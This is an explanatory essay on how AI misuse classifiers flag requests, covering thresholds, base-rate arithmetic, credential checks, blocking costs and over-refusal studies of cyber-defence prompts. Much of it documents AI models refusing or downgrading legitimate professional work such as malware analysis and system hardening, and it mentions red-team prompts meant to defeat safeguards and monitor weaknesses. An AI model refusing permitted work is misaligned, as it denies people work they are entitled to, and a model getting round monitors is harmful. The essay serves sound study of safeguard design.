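# How AI misuse detection can tell people who work with dangerous material from people who mean harm

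## How misuse detection works and why professionals set it off

AI misuse detection is the automated screening that companies run on the use of their AI models to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks, weapons, abuse and other harms. It also stops people whose jobs involve that material. Suppose someone uploads a piece of ransomware and writes, "This crashes as soon as it starts in my virtual machine. Find out why and get it running." A malware analyst might send this because she has to watch the program run on an isolated machine to learn what it does to files. An attacker might send the same message and file because he is testing the ransomware before he releases it.

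Written rules do not settle the analyst's case. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a list of cybersecurity uses that it wants its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 to allow or stop. It lists reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, and the analyst is doing both at once. Anthropic also warns on a separate help page that its checks may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, so even the benign half of her work could be affected.

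### From request to score

A misuse classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that labels requests or answers as likely misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. For example, a reporter who asks for a summary of a leaked archive can set off the classifier because of one document in it. The checks also cover earlier messages, so a user who has triggered the classifier once may trigger it again with an innocent follow-up while the original request is still part of the conversation.

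Some classifiers also score the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that first scores the request alone. While the model writes its answer, the system scores the answer in batches, together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's basic method for training a misuse detector. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers create variations of these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known tricks for getting round safeguards.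 They then add harmless requests and train a second language model to tell harmful from harmless. To change the boundary, a company rewrites the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the model. Anthropic did this for biology in August 2026, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A classifier trained this way can easily learn to recognise vocabulary instead of intent. Weapons, malware and self-harm come up in journalism, clinical work and network defence as well as in crime. To address this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released classifier with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, pairs every harmful subcategory with generated harmless counterparts that have the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent or framing. This seems like the right idea, but it can work only if the difference in intent shows up somewhere in the text, and in the ransomware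 request it does not. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds that verdicts change with the wording of a request rather than with its intent.

What comes out of the classifier is a number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write down the rule for a probe, a small and cheap classifier that Google DeepMind runs on the internal activations of its Gemini models. The system acts on a request when

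σ(f(X) + b) > τ

X denotes the main model's activations as it processes the prompt, f is the function learned in training, b is a constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. A legitimate request that scores above τ is a false positive, and a harmful request that scores below it is a false negative. Lowering τ catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

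The method for choosing the threshold τ matters a lot for professionals. In their experiments, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. Their training and test data included harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but the validation data they used to set the threshold did not. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both procedures protect the average user, but neither limits how often the classifier flags penetration testers, because they are a tiny part of ordinary traffic.

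Large systems usually use more than one score. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model to judge, which was necessary less than 10% of the time. In the Anthropic system, a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends roughly a tenth of it to a second stage that uses more. A first-stage alarm on its own may only make the user wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar process from the user's side, in which the response takes longer than usual and then continues if the check clears it.

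None of these mechanisms separates the analyst from the attacker. If both send the same text and file and the classifier receives nothing else, it gives them the same score, so any threshold either allows both or blocks both. Either result is wrong for one of them, and the company can only choose which error to make. Telling them apart requires a context signal, meaning information beyond the wording that bears on intent, such as the account's history. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things Anthropic is using to block fewer legitimate requests.

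### Four outcomes

Users tend to call everything that can happen next a "refusal", and the software reinforces the habit. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the company's developer interface returns the same code, "refusal", whether a classifier blocks the exchange or the model itself refuses. A second field, which identifies the classifier that fired, is worth checking because the four possible outcomes affect the user differently and have different remedies.

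In a model refusal, the main model itself declines because its developers trained it to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also runs classifiers. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's "response steering", in which the system adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier flags a conversation. What looks like the model's own refusal may therefore have started with a classifier. The user loses the answer, but the conversation stays open, so they can explain their purpose, narrow the task or try another model.

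When a classifier blocks a request, it either stops the request before the model answers or cuts the answer off partway, and explaining oneself to the model afterwards does not undo the block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges developers for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and the charge applies where it measures few false positives. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked before any output still pays for it. Blocked users can edit the message, remove the offending file, report the mistake, or apply for verified access, which loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. OpenAI advises users to narrow the request and leave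 out exploit details they do not need, but adds that rewording does not change whether a request is allowed.

With a fallback, the user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. When the classifiers on Fable 5 fire, biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. The ransomware analyst would get Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may block her again. Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. OpenAI had a similar arrangement in its coding tool Codex in spring 2026. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post, that flagged requests went to the older GPT-5.2, with a notice in the product and the model's name in the logs. Answers from a fallback model are lower in quality, and someone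 who misses the notice may conclude that the stronger model is bad at security work.

Account action affects more than a single request and includes warnings, suspensions, bans and reports to the authorities. Anthropic bases such measures partly on patterns. For possible cyber misuse, it summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries for problems that no single exchange reveals. Under OpenAI's rules for developers, in *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. A user who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. One tester's legitimate exploit work could therefore, at least on paper, take a company's product offline for a week.

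A company can also act against an account without knowing what the user intended. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers whose activity looked close to bioweapons work, though it had not established whether they were trying to make a pathogen.

### What makes ordinary work look harmful

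Requests like these are routine in their professions:

| Who asks | The request | What makes it look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | "Write a working exploit for this bug in our login page." | A working exploit is what an intruder needs. |
| Red-teamer testing an AI model | "Write twenty prompts that might get our chatbot to drop its safety rules." | The prompts are themselves attempts to defeat safeguards. |
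| Biologist | "Which components of this snake venom lower blood pressure most?" | It could be a search for a potent toxin. |
| Clinician | "At what dose does this antidepressant become fatal?" | A person planning suicide might ask the same thing. |
| Journalist | "Translate this extremist recruitment leaflet." | The answer will be extremist propaganda. |
| Content moderator | "Which of these posts break our hate speech rule, and why?" | The message is full of slurs and threats. |

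The journalist and the moderator are up against the distinction between use and mention: between making a harmful statement and quoting or analysing one. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, illustrate it with bananas. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. They gave language models hateful or false statements along with replies that quoted and rebutted them. GPT-4, a very old model by now, took the rebuttal for the real thing in 20% of the hate speech cases and 23% of the misinformation cases. It also mattered for moderation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the rebuttals where it had missed the distinction, and under 5% where it had got it right. (Some texts may simply be confusing in both respects, so this is not proof that the one error causes the other.)

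Some harmful content is unsafe even when it is only mentioned. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with innocuous instructions such as "translate" or "summarise". Just over half of the translations were judged harmful. Chu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, and point out that a translators' code of ethics requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. Their objection is reasonable for weapon instructions, which work just as well in translation. But they judged harm mainly by running an automated moderation model on the output, and a faithful translation of a hateful leaflet, which is what the journalist asked for, will be hateful.

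The weapon instructions raise a different problem, called dual-use, in which the same help serves both legitimate work and harm. The use-mention distinction is about whether a text makes a threat or only reports one, while dual-use is about what an answer enables. Quoting a slur in a news story gives nobody a new capability, but quoting a recipe for a nerve agent gives the reader the recipe. In biology, the help needed for legitimate work and for harm can be identical. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

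The two problems probably need different fixes. A system that interpreted text better could in principle sort out most cases of use and mention, since the quotation and the rebuttal are both in the text. For dual-use work, the missing fact is often outside the text. Anthropic concedes in its list for Fable 5 that legitimate penetration testing differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Until it has better controls on who gets access, the company intends to block such work for everyone, along with many lower-risk requests that fall within a deliberate safety margin.

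This makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic's post on biology defines it as the classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and professional virology is inside that scope. If a vaccine researcher loses access to Fable 5 because of her work, the classifier was correct by Anthropic's definition, even though it produced a false positive in the ordinary sense of a legitimate request treated as misuse.

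### Policy and enforcement

A company's classifiers can block work that its policy allows, so users should check both. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, bans creating malware and exploiting systems without the owner's permission. The same section does not prohibit lawful security research, testing or tool development on systems "you own or operate", with the system owner's authorisation, or within an authorised bug bounty programme or disclosure policy. The policy therefore allows authorised penetration testing, but the classifiers on Fable 5 are supposed to block it. The policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and OpenAI gives the same assurance about its notices of additional checks.

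That assurance has limits. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access, when it only suspects a violation. The mention of warnings is a recent addition, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives such terms. OpenAI can withdraw access because of accumulated flags, even if no single flag established a violation. The exemption for testing one's own systems also does not cover red-teamers who want to test Claude itself, because bypassing the safeguards in Anthropic's products requires the company's prior authorisation.

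In November 2026, a developer complained that cyber safeguards had disrupted his work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He had asked it to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project, which the policy plainly permits. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, but the safeguards then made the session unusable, and he finished the job with an open-weight model. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), which recounts the episode, notes that he did not name the Claude model involved. It attributes the problem to the technology rather than the rules, because a filter cannot determine whose project it is.

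## What probability theory says about inferring intent from a request

A filter that cannot verify whose project it is scanning can still estimate how likely a request is to be malicious. But Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies that when misuse is rare, even a good filter will be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The classifier then flags 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 1.9% of the roughly 5,100 flags are correct.

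*PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula:

precision = R × r / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, R is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, FPR is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, and r is the base rate, here 1 in 10,000. Because r is so small, most flags are false. Catching every malicious request would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting FPR from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,500.

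Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the case of software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

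Axelsson worried that a security officer who receives the false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, the false alarms affect users instead, and nobody at the company has to notice them.

Test results can give the wrong impression. With the same error rates, the invented classifier would have a precision of 99.5% on a test set in which half the requests are malicious. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the world and common in benchmarks. They therefore avoid F1, a popular score that depends on the proportion of misuse in the test set, and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. This makes monitors comparable, but 10% is a very loose limit for a system that blocks people. On the invented traffic,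 it would mean about 100,000 false flags a day.

Real systems can do better than 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for a predecessor. Those figures include both correct and incorrect flags. If the traffic had contained 100 malicious requests per million and the system had caught 95 of them, only 19% of its flags would have been correct, though that is ten times the share in the invented case.

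### What an average hides

The false flags fall unevenly. Suppose that specialists such as penetration testers and virologists send 1% of the legitimate requests, about 10,000, and that the classifier flags 20% of those, or 2,000. If it also flags 0.3% of everyone else's legitimate requests, or about 3,000, the overall false-flag rate is still 0.5%, but the specialists receive 40% of the false flags.

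A specialist who sends 30 requests has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.8³⁰) of being blocked at least once, compared with about 9% for anyone else who sends 30 requests.

This calculation assumes that requests are independent, which is not quite right. The same person tends to send similar requests, and a flagged message can keep triggering blocks while it remains in the conversation. In the most extreme case, the classifier would flag every request from 20% of specialists, who could not do their work at all, and none from the rest. A group average of 20% fits both this case and independent requests, so telling them apart requires figures for individual users.

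The overall flag rate puts a ceiling on the rate for any one group. If a group sends a share s of all requests, the classifier can flag at most (overall rate ÷ s) of that group's requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates from Anthropic's published usage data that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. Cunningham and colleagues measured an overall flag rate of 0.05%, so their system flagged at most about 6% of pathogen queries, though this is rough because the two figures come from different samples of traffic. At that ceiling, someone who sent 30 such queries would have an 84% chance of at least one block. The category presumably includes a lot of students' homework, so the rate for working virologists could be well above 6%.

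*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements for security work. The researchers trained a probe on an AI model from their company, Reflection AI. They fixed the probe's thresholds on one set of data, then ran it on ordinary coding sessions and harmless cybersecurity requests. Kramár and colleagues made a similar comparison for their Gemini probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier.

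| Detector | Ordinary coding wrongly flagged | Harmless security requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, sensitive setting | 0.56% | 5.73% |
| Alfano and colleagues, strict setting | 0.09% | 2.00% |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% |

The gap is roughly tenfold for the selected probe and almost fiftyfold for the language model. Both did even worse on conversations with several turns, where the probe flagged 11.48% of the harmless ones about security and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 19.67%. The figures from Alfano and colleagues probably understate the gap, because they are based on whole coding sessions, some enormously long, but only single security requests.

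The two settings of the Reflection AI probe also illustrate the effect of raising the threshold in response to complaints. At the higher threshold, false flags fell by a factor of six on ordinary coding but by a factor of less than three on security requests. The 0.09% corresponds to three sessions out of 3,217, so the exact factor is uncertain. An average over all traffic would mostly have reflected the larger improvement. The higher threshold also reduced the share of harmful requests caught from 78.7% to 67.6%.

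### What can separate two people who send the same words

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the sender is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the sender is legitimate. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

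For the invented traffic as a whole, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95% ÷ 0.5%, or 190, which raises the odds that a request is malicious from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 53. For specialist work, the ratio is only 95% ÷ 20%, or 4.75, because the classifier flags so much legitimate work of that kind. If all 100 malicious requests resemble specialist work, there is one malicious request for every 100 legitimate ones in that group before a flag, and one for every 21 after it. A specialist's request therefore starts with much higher odds of being malicious than the average request, and a flag raises those odds by a much smaller factor.

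If a malware analyst and an attacker send identical text, the likelihood ratio is the same for both. A better classifier could more accurately estimate what share of the people who send a given request mean harm, but it could not identify them from the text.

This also limits what a second check can do. In Cunningham and colleagues' live test, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which cleared about 99% of it. That is a big improvement, but the second stage was examining the same exchange more carefully, so it can correct a misreading of the text and cannot supply the missing fact about the sender.

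Adding up flags over time has a similar weakness. A specialist who sends 30 requests, each with a 20% chance of a flag, gets six flags on average. An attacker who hides six malicious requests among 24 ordinary ones also gets about six, while the average user gets about 0.1. An account's flag count therefore separates specialists and attackers from average users, but account actions that depend on it have almost no basis for telling a specialist from an attacker.

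If attackers type "I am an authorised penetration tester" as often as professionals do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate of the user's intent. It could even count against the user if attackers routinely include such claims and professionals rarely do. Wybitul objects to existing safeguards because the context they use comes mostly from the user, who can make it up.

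A credential that is hard to fake can be strong evidence of legitimate use. If 80% of professionals hold one and 1% of attackers do, holding it multiplies the odds of legitimate use by 80. The table applies this to the invented traffic, assuming that the classifier flags people with and without the credential equally often.

| Flagged requests | Legitimate | Malicious | Legitimate per malicious |
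|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 5,000 | 95 | 53 |
| Specialist work | 2,000 | 95 | 21 |
| Specialist work, with credential | 1,600 | 1 | 1,684 |
| Specialist work, without credential | 400 | 94 | 4 |

If the company stopped blocking credential holders, it would allow 1,600 more legitimate requests a day and about one more malicious request. Moving the threshold can't produce nearly as good a trade-off. If attackers had the credential 5% of the time, for example through stolen accounts, the factor would fall from 80 to 16, and about five malicious requests would get through.

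The last row shows that asking for a credential hurts professionals who do not have one. Before the company asked, 4.5% of flagged specialist requests were malicious. Among people who cannot produce the credential, the figure is 19%, so a company that reasons correctly will trust these professionals less than it did before. Some of them may be freelancers, or work in countries that do not issue the credential. Wybitul acknowledges the problem for users in those countries and suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

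A company also can't keep multiplying ratios for every fact it learns about someone. A university email address, an institutional affiliation and a biosafety certificate often come from the same employer, so once the company knows one of them, the others provide less evidence than they would alone.

### Why a useful signal must cost the impostor more

The 80% and the 1% can change, because once a credential unlocks something valuable, attackers have a reason to get one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed the same problem for employers, who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and have to rely on things like education. In his model, a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if acquiring it takes the good ones less money or effort. Otherwise everyone makes the same decision about whether to acquire it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

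In Spence's worked example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit for an employer, and workers in a second group each produce 2. An amount of education y costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so a worker who gets no education ends up with 1. Getting y* of education leaves a worker in the first group with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is greater than 1. It leaves a worker in the second group with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

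A typed claim fails the test because anyone can make it without effort. A professional certificate can pass because a real virologist already has one for her job, while an impostor would need to forge it, steal it or spend years earning it. Spence counts time and psychological burdens as costs, as well as money, which helps to explain how a cheap identity check could still be informative. Wybitul puts the price of such checks at under $2 per user and says they would serve mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The fee will not stop anybody, but being identifiable is a much greater burden for someone who is planning a crime.

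The example also shows that a requirement can be needlessly strict. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 keeps out nobody new and only increases the burden on qualified workers. Likewise, once verification is hard enough to deter impostors, more paperwork burdens professionals with no added benefit.

The analogy is too optimistic in one respect. In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount from passing as productive, but a well-funded attacker may value access to a restricted model far more than a graduate student does. The check then has to burden the attacker enough to outweigh the value of access while remaining manageable for the student, and for some kinds of work there may be no such check.

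### When to block people who are probably innocent

Even with good signals, some uncertainty will remain, and the company has to decide what to do about it. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the company knows. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and C_fn the cost of letting a malicious one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

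p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of this rule and applies it to credit card purchases. A bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent purchase, and annoys a customer when it refuses a legitimate one, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss. Elkan also assumes that stopping a fraud is worth $20 and that the bank earns 2% on a legitimate purchase. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, and a $100 purchase once it exceeds about 15%. Just above either threshold, most of the purchases it refuses are legitimate.

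The last column in the table of flagged requests above also gives the break-even point for this rule. Blocking everything the classifier flags is worthwhile if one missed malicious request does more harm than 53 wrongful blocks. That is debatable for a request to write a clumsy phishing email, but easy to believe for help with a pathogen. Suppose one missed request in a million led to an outbreak costing $1 trillion. Each missed request would then cost $1 million on average. If a wrongful block costs $100, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the company should block a group of requests even if 9,998 out of every 10,000 are innocent. Numbers like these lead naturally to a wide safety margin like Anthropic's. Even holders of the credential in the table would not be exempt, because about 0.06% of their flagged requests are malicious, which is above the threshold.

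The same argument would justify shutting down the service if a missed malicious request did enough harm. The hypothetical classifier misses five malicious requests a day, which pass along with about 995,000 legitimate ones. If a missed request did more than about 199,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the company should block all of those too. A company that continues to answer unflagged requests is implicitly assuming that the ratio is below some such threshold, and it is reasonable to ask what ratio it assumes.

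Kramár and colleagues are unusually explicit about their weights: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests. These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. In the invented traffic, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, while one percentage point of missed attacks is a single request. At that base rate, the weights make each missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the weight for false alarms is ten times larger.

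The weight of 2 also gives security requests more importance than it seems to. If they make up 1% of traffic, wrongly flagging one counts about four times as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary request. But the weight had no effect on the threshold, because the validation data left out security requests.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces C_fp. If that model still does most of the job, a wrongful flag might cost the user $20 instead of $100, and the threshold falls to about a fifth of its previous value. Each false positive then does less damage, but the company has good reason to accept more of them. A professional could reasonably prefer a rare outright block to constant downgrades, depending on how well the weaker model does their work.

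The company could also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. Waiting seems better suited to decisions about accounts than to a single dangerous answer, which the company cannot take back once the user has it.

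### Weak points of the rule

The rule needs a value for p, which depends on a base rate that companies can only estimate. If the invented traffic contained 10 malicious requests instead of 100, only 0.2% of flags would be correct. If it contained 1,000, 16% would be. Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in the intrusion detection example were subjective. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates instead of a single one. In its example, a defence against deepfake fraud stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. At a base rate of 1%, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the same error rates, about 8% would be.

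The classifier's score can't be used as p, because training data usually contain a much larger share of misuse than real traffic does. Alfano and colleagues, for example, gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight in training. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. If a classifier trained on a half-and-half mixture assigns a 99% probability that a request is malicious, but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is, the correct probability is about 1%.

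Pramod and colleagues avoid the need for a base rate by setting a limit on the false positive rate and catching as much misuse as possible within it. A company can check whether it is keeping to the limit by testing on harmless requests alone. But meeting the limit does not show whether the misuse stopped justifies the legitimate requests blocked. Blocking 0.5% of legitimate requests is easier to justify if it stops 95 attacks than if it stops one.

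The harm from each kind of error is at least as uncertain as the base rate, partly because most of it falls on people outside the company. When a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher, the company may lose a subscription, while future patients may wait months longer for a vaccine. When it misses an attack, the victims suffer most of the harm, although the company may face lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that counts only its own losses will probably block too much where the feared event is spectacular and traceable to its model, and too little where the harm is scattered, as with small scams.

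False positives can also cause the kind of harm the classifier is meant to prevent. Alfano and colleagues describe how models uncovered critical vulnerabilities in foundational software in October 2026 and cyberattacks increased. If a classifier stops a defender from finding or fixing a flaw at such a time, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. C_fp should include this harm, which could be much larger than the inconvenience to the defender.

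Finally, C_fn should include only the harm that a block actually prevents. If a share d of the attackers whom the company blocks succeed anyway with another model, the threshold becomes

p > C_fp / (C_fp + (1 − d) × C_fn)

If d is 90%, blocking everything the hypothetical classifier flags is justified only if a missed malicious request is at least about 526 times as harmful as a wrongful block, instead of 53 times. Any harm that a fallback model still helps an attacker do reduces the benefit of blocking in the same way.

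But professionals can switch models too, which lowers C_fp. The developer who finished his security fix with an open-weight model lost only some time and patience. If other models serve attackers and professionals equally well, both costs shrink by the same proportion and the threshold does not change. Substitutes weaken the case for blocking most when attackers can use them and professionals cannot, for instance because a hospital or bank allows its staff only one approved model.

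## Controlled tests of what triggers a wrongful refusal

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends partly on how often it stops legitimate work, and a company that wants fewer of these errors has to know what triggers them. Researchers can study both the frequency and the triggers by giving a model requests they know are legitimate and counting the refusals.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that look unsafe. A typical prompt would ask how to "kill" a frozen computer process. *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, made by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded bad. It also includes 600 harmful prompts, so a model can't get a good result just by answering everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the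 harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878 (1 would mean identical rankings).

These tests are now largely too easy for recent models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. The classic over-refusal sets were "close to saturated", meaning that the models answered almost everything. But a model can pass the classic tests by understanding what a programmer means by killing a process, and still handle harder cases badly, such as an analyst who wants ransomware to run.

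### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one answer, from the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers, at the AI data company Scale AI, collected the prompts at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because all the prompts came from a sanctioned event, the researchers knew that the senders were legitimate, which is rarely possible with ordinary traffic.

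The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether they contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass", and whether they contained a phrase suggesting authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side in a security exercise). They report only percentages for these groups, so the counts in this table are estimates based on those percentages.

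| Prompts | Refusal rate | Approximate number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 118 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| With an authorisation phrase | 21.8% | 135 |
| Without one | 11.6% | 2,255 |
| With an attack word and an authorisation phrase | 50.0% | 10 |
| With an attack word only | 28.7% | 108 |

The gap for attack words is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups contain different prompts from different students, not matched pairs, though Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as semantically equivalent. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something more dangerous than one who writes "firewall". Attack words also can't explain most of the refusals, because about 255 of the 291 were responses to prompts that contained none of them.

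### Did saying "I'm authorised" make things worse?

The result on authorisation is the most surprising in the study. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely. The second would be reasonable, because the claims are easy to fake.

Another possible explanation is that people justify themselves when they know a request looks bad, so the request causes both the justification and the refusal. The list of phrases makes this harder to rule out, because it includes "pentest", "our network" and "defender". A student who asked how to switch off Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, would probably count as having claimed authorisation.

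Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the authorisation phrases from prompts while keeping the technical content, to separate the effect of claiming authorisation from that of the request itself. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups because it compares two versions of the same request, but the drop amounts to only about 11 refusals.

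The rewriting also changed more than the claim. In the paper's one printed example, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for "a cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused, but it answered a version that still mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and replaced "to train our cyber athletes" with "to enhance our skills". It is hard to say which change, if any, made the difference.

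According to the paper, the models had refused these prompts before they were rewritten. If the researchers resent only refused prompts, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the prompts might have succeeded the second time even without changes. Resending the original prompts would have shown how often this happens, but the study reports no such check.

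The 50.0% figure is much weaker evidence. It appears to represent 5 refusals out of 10 prompts, and a result at least that high would turn up about 15% of the time even if the authorisation phrases made no difference.

So these models may have penalised claims of authorisation, but the study does not establish that they did. Experiments that change only the stated role or purpose can test this more directly. Campbell and colleagues also had no prompts from attackers, so they could not measure whether attackers make such claims more or less often than defenders.

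### What the refused prompts had in common

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from the text of the prompts. They used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

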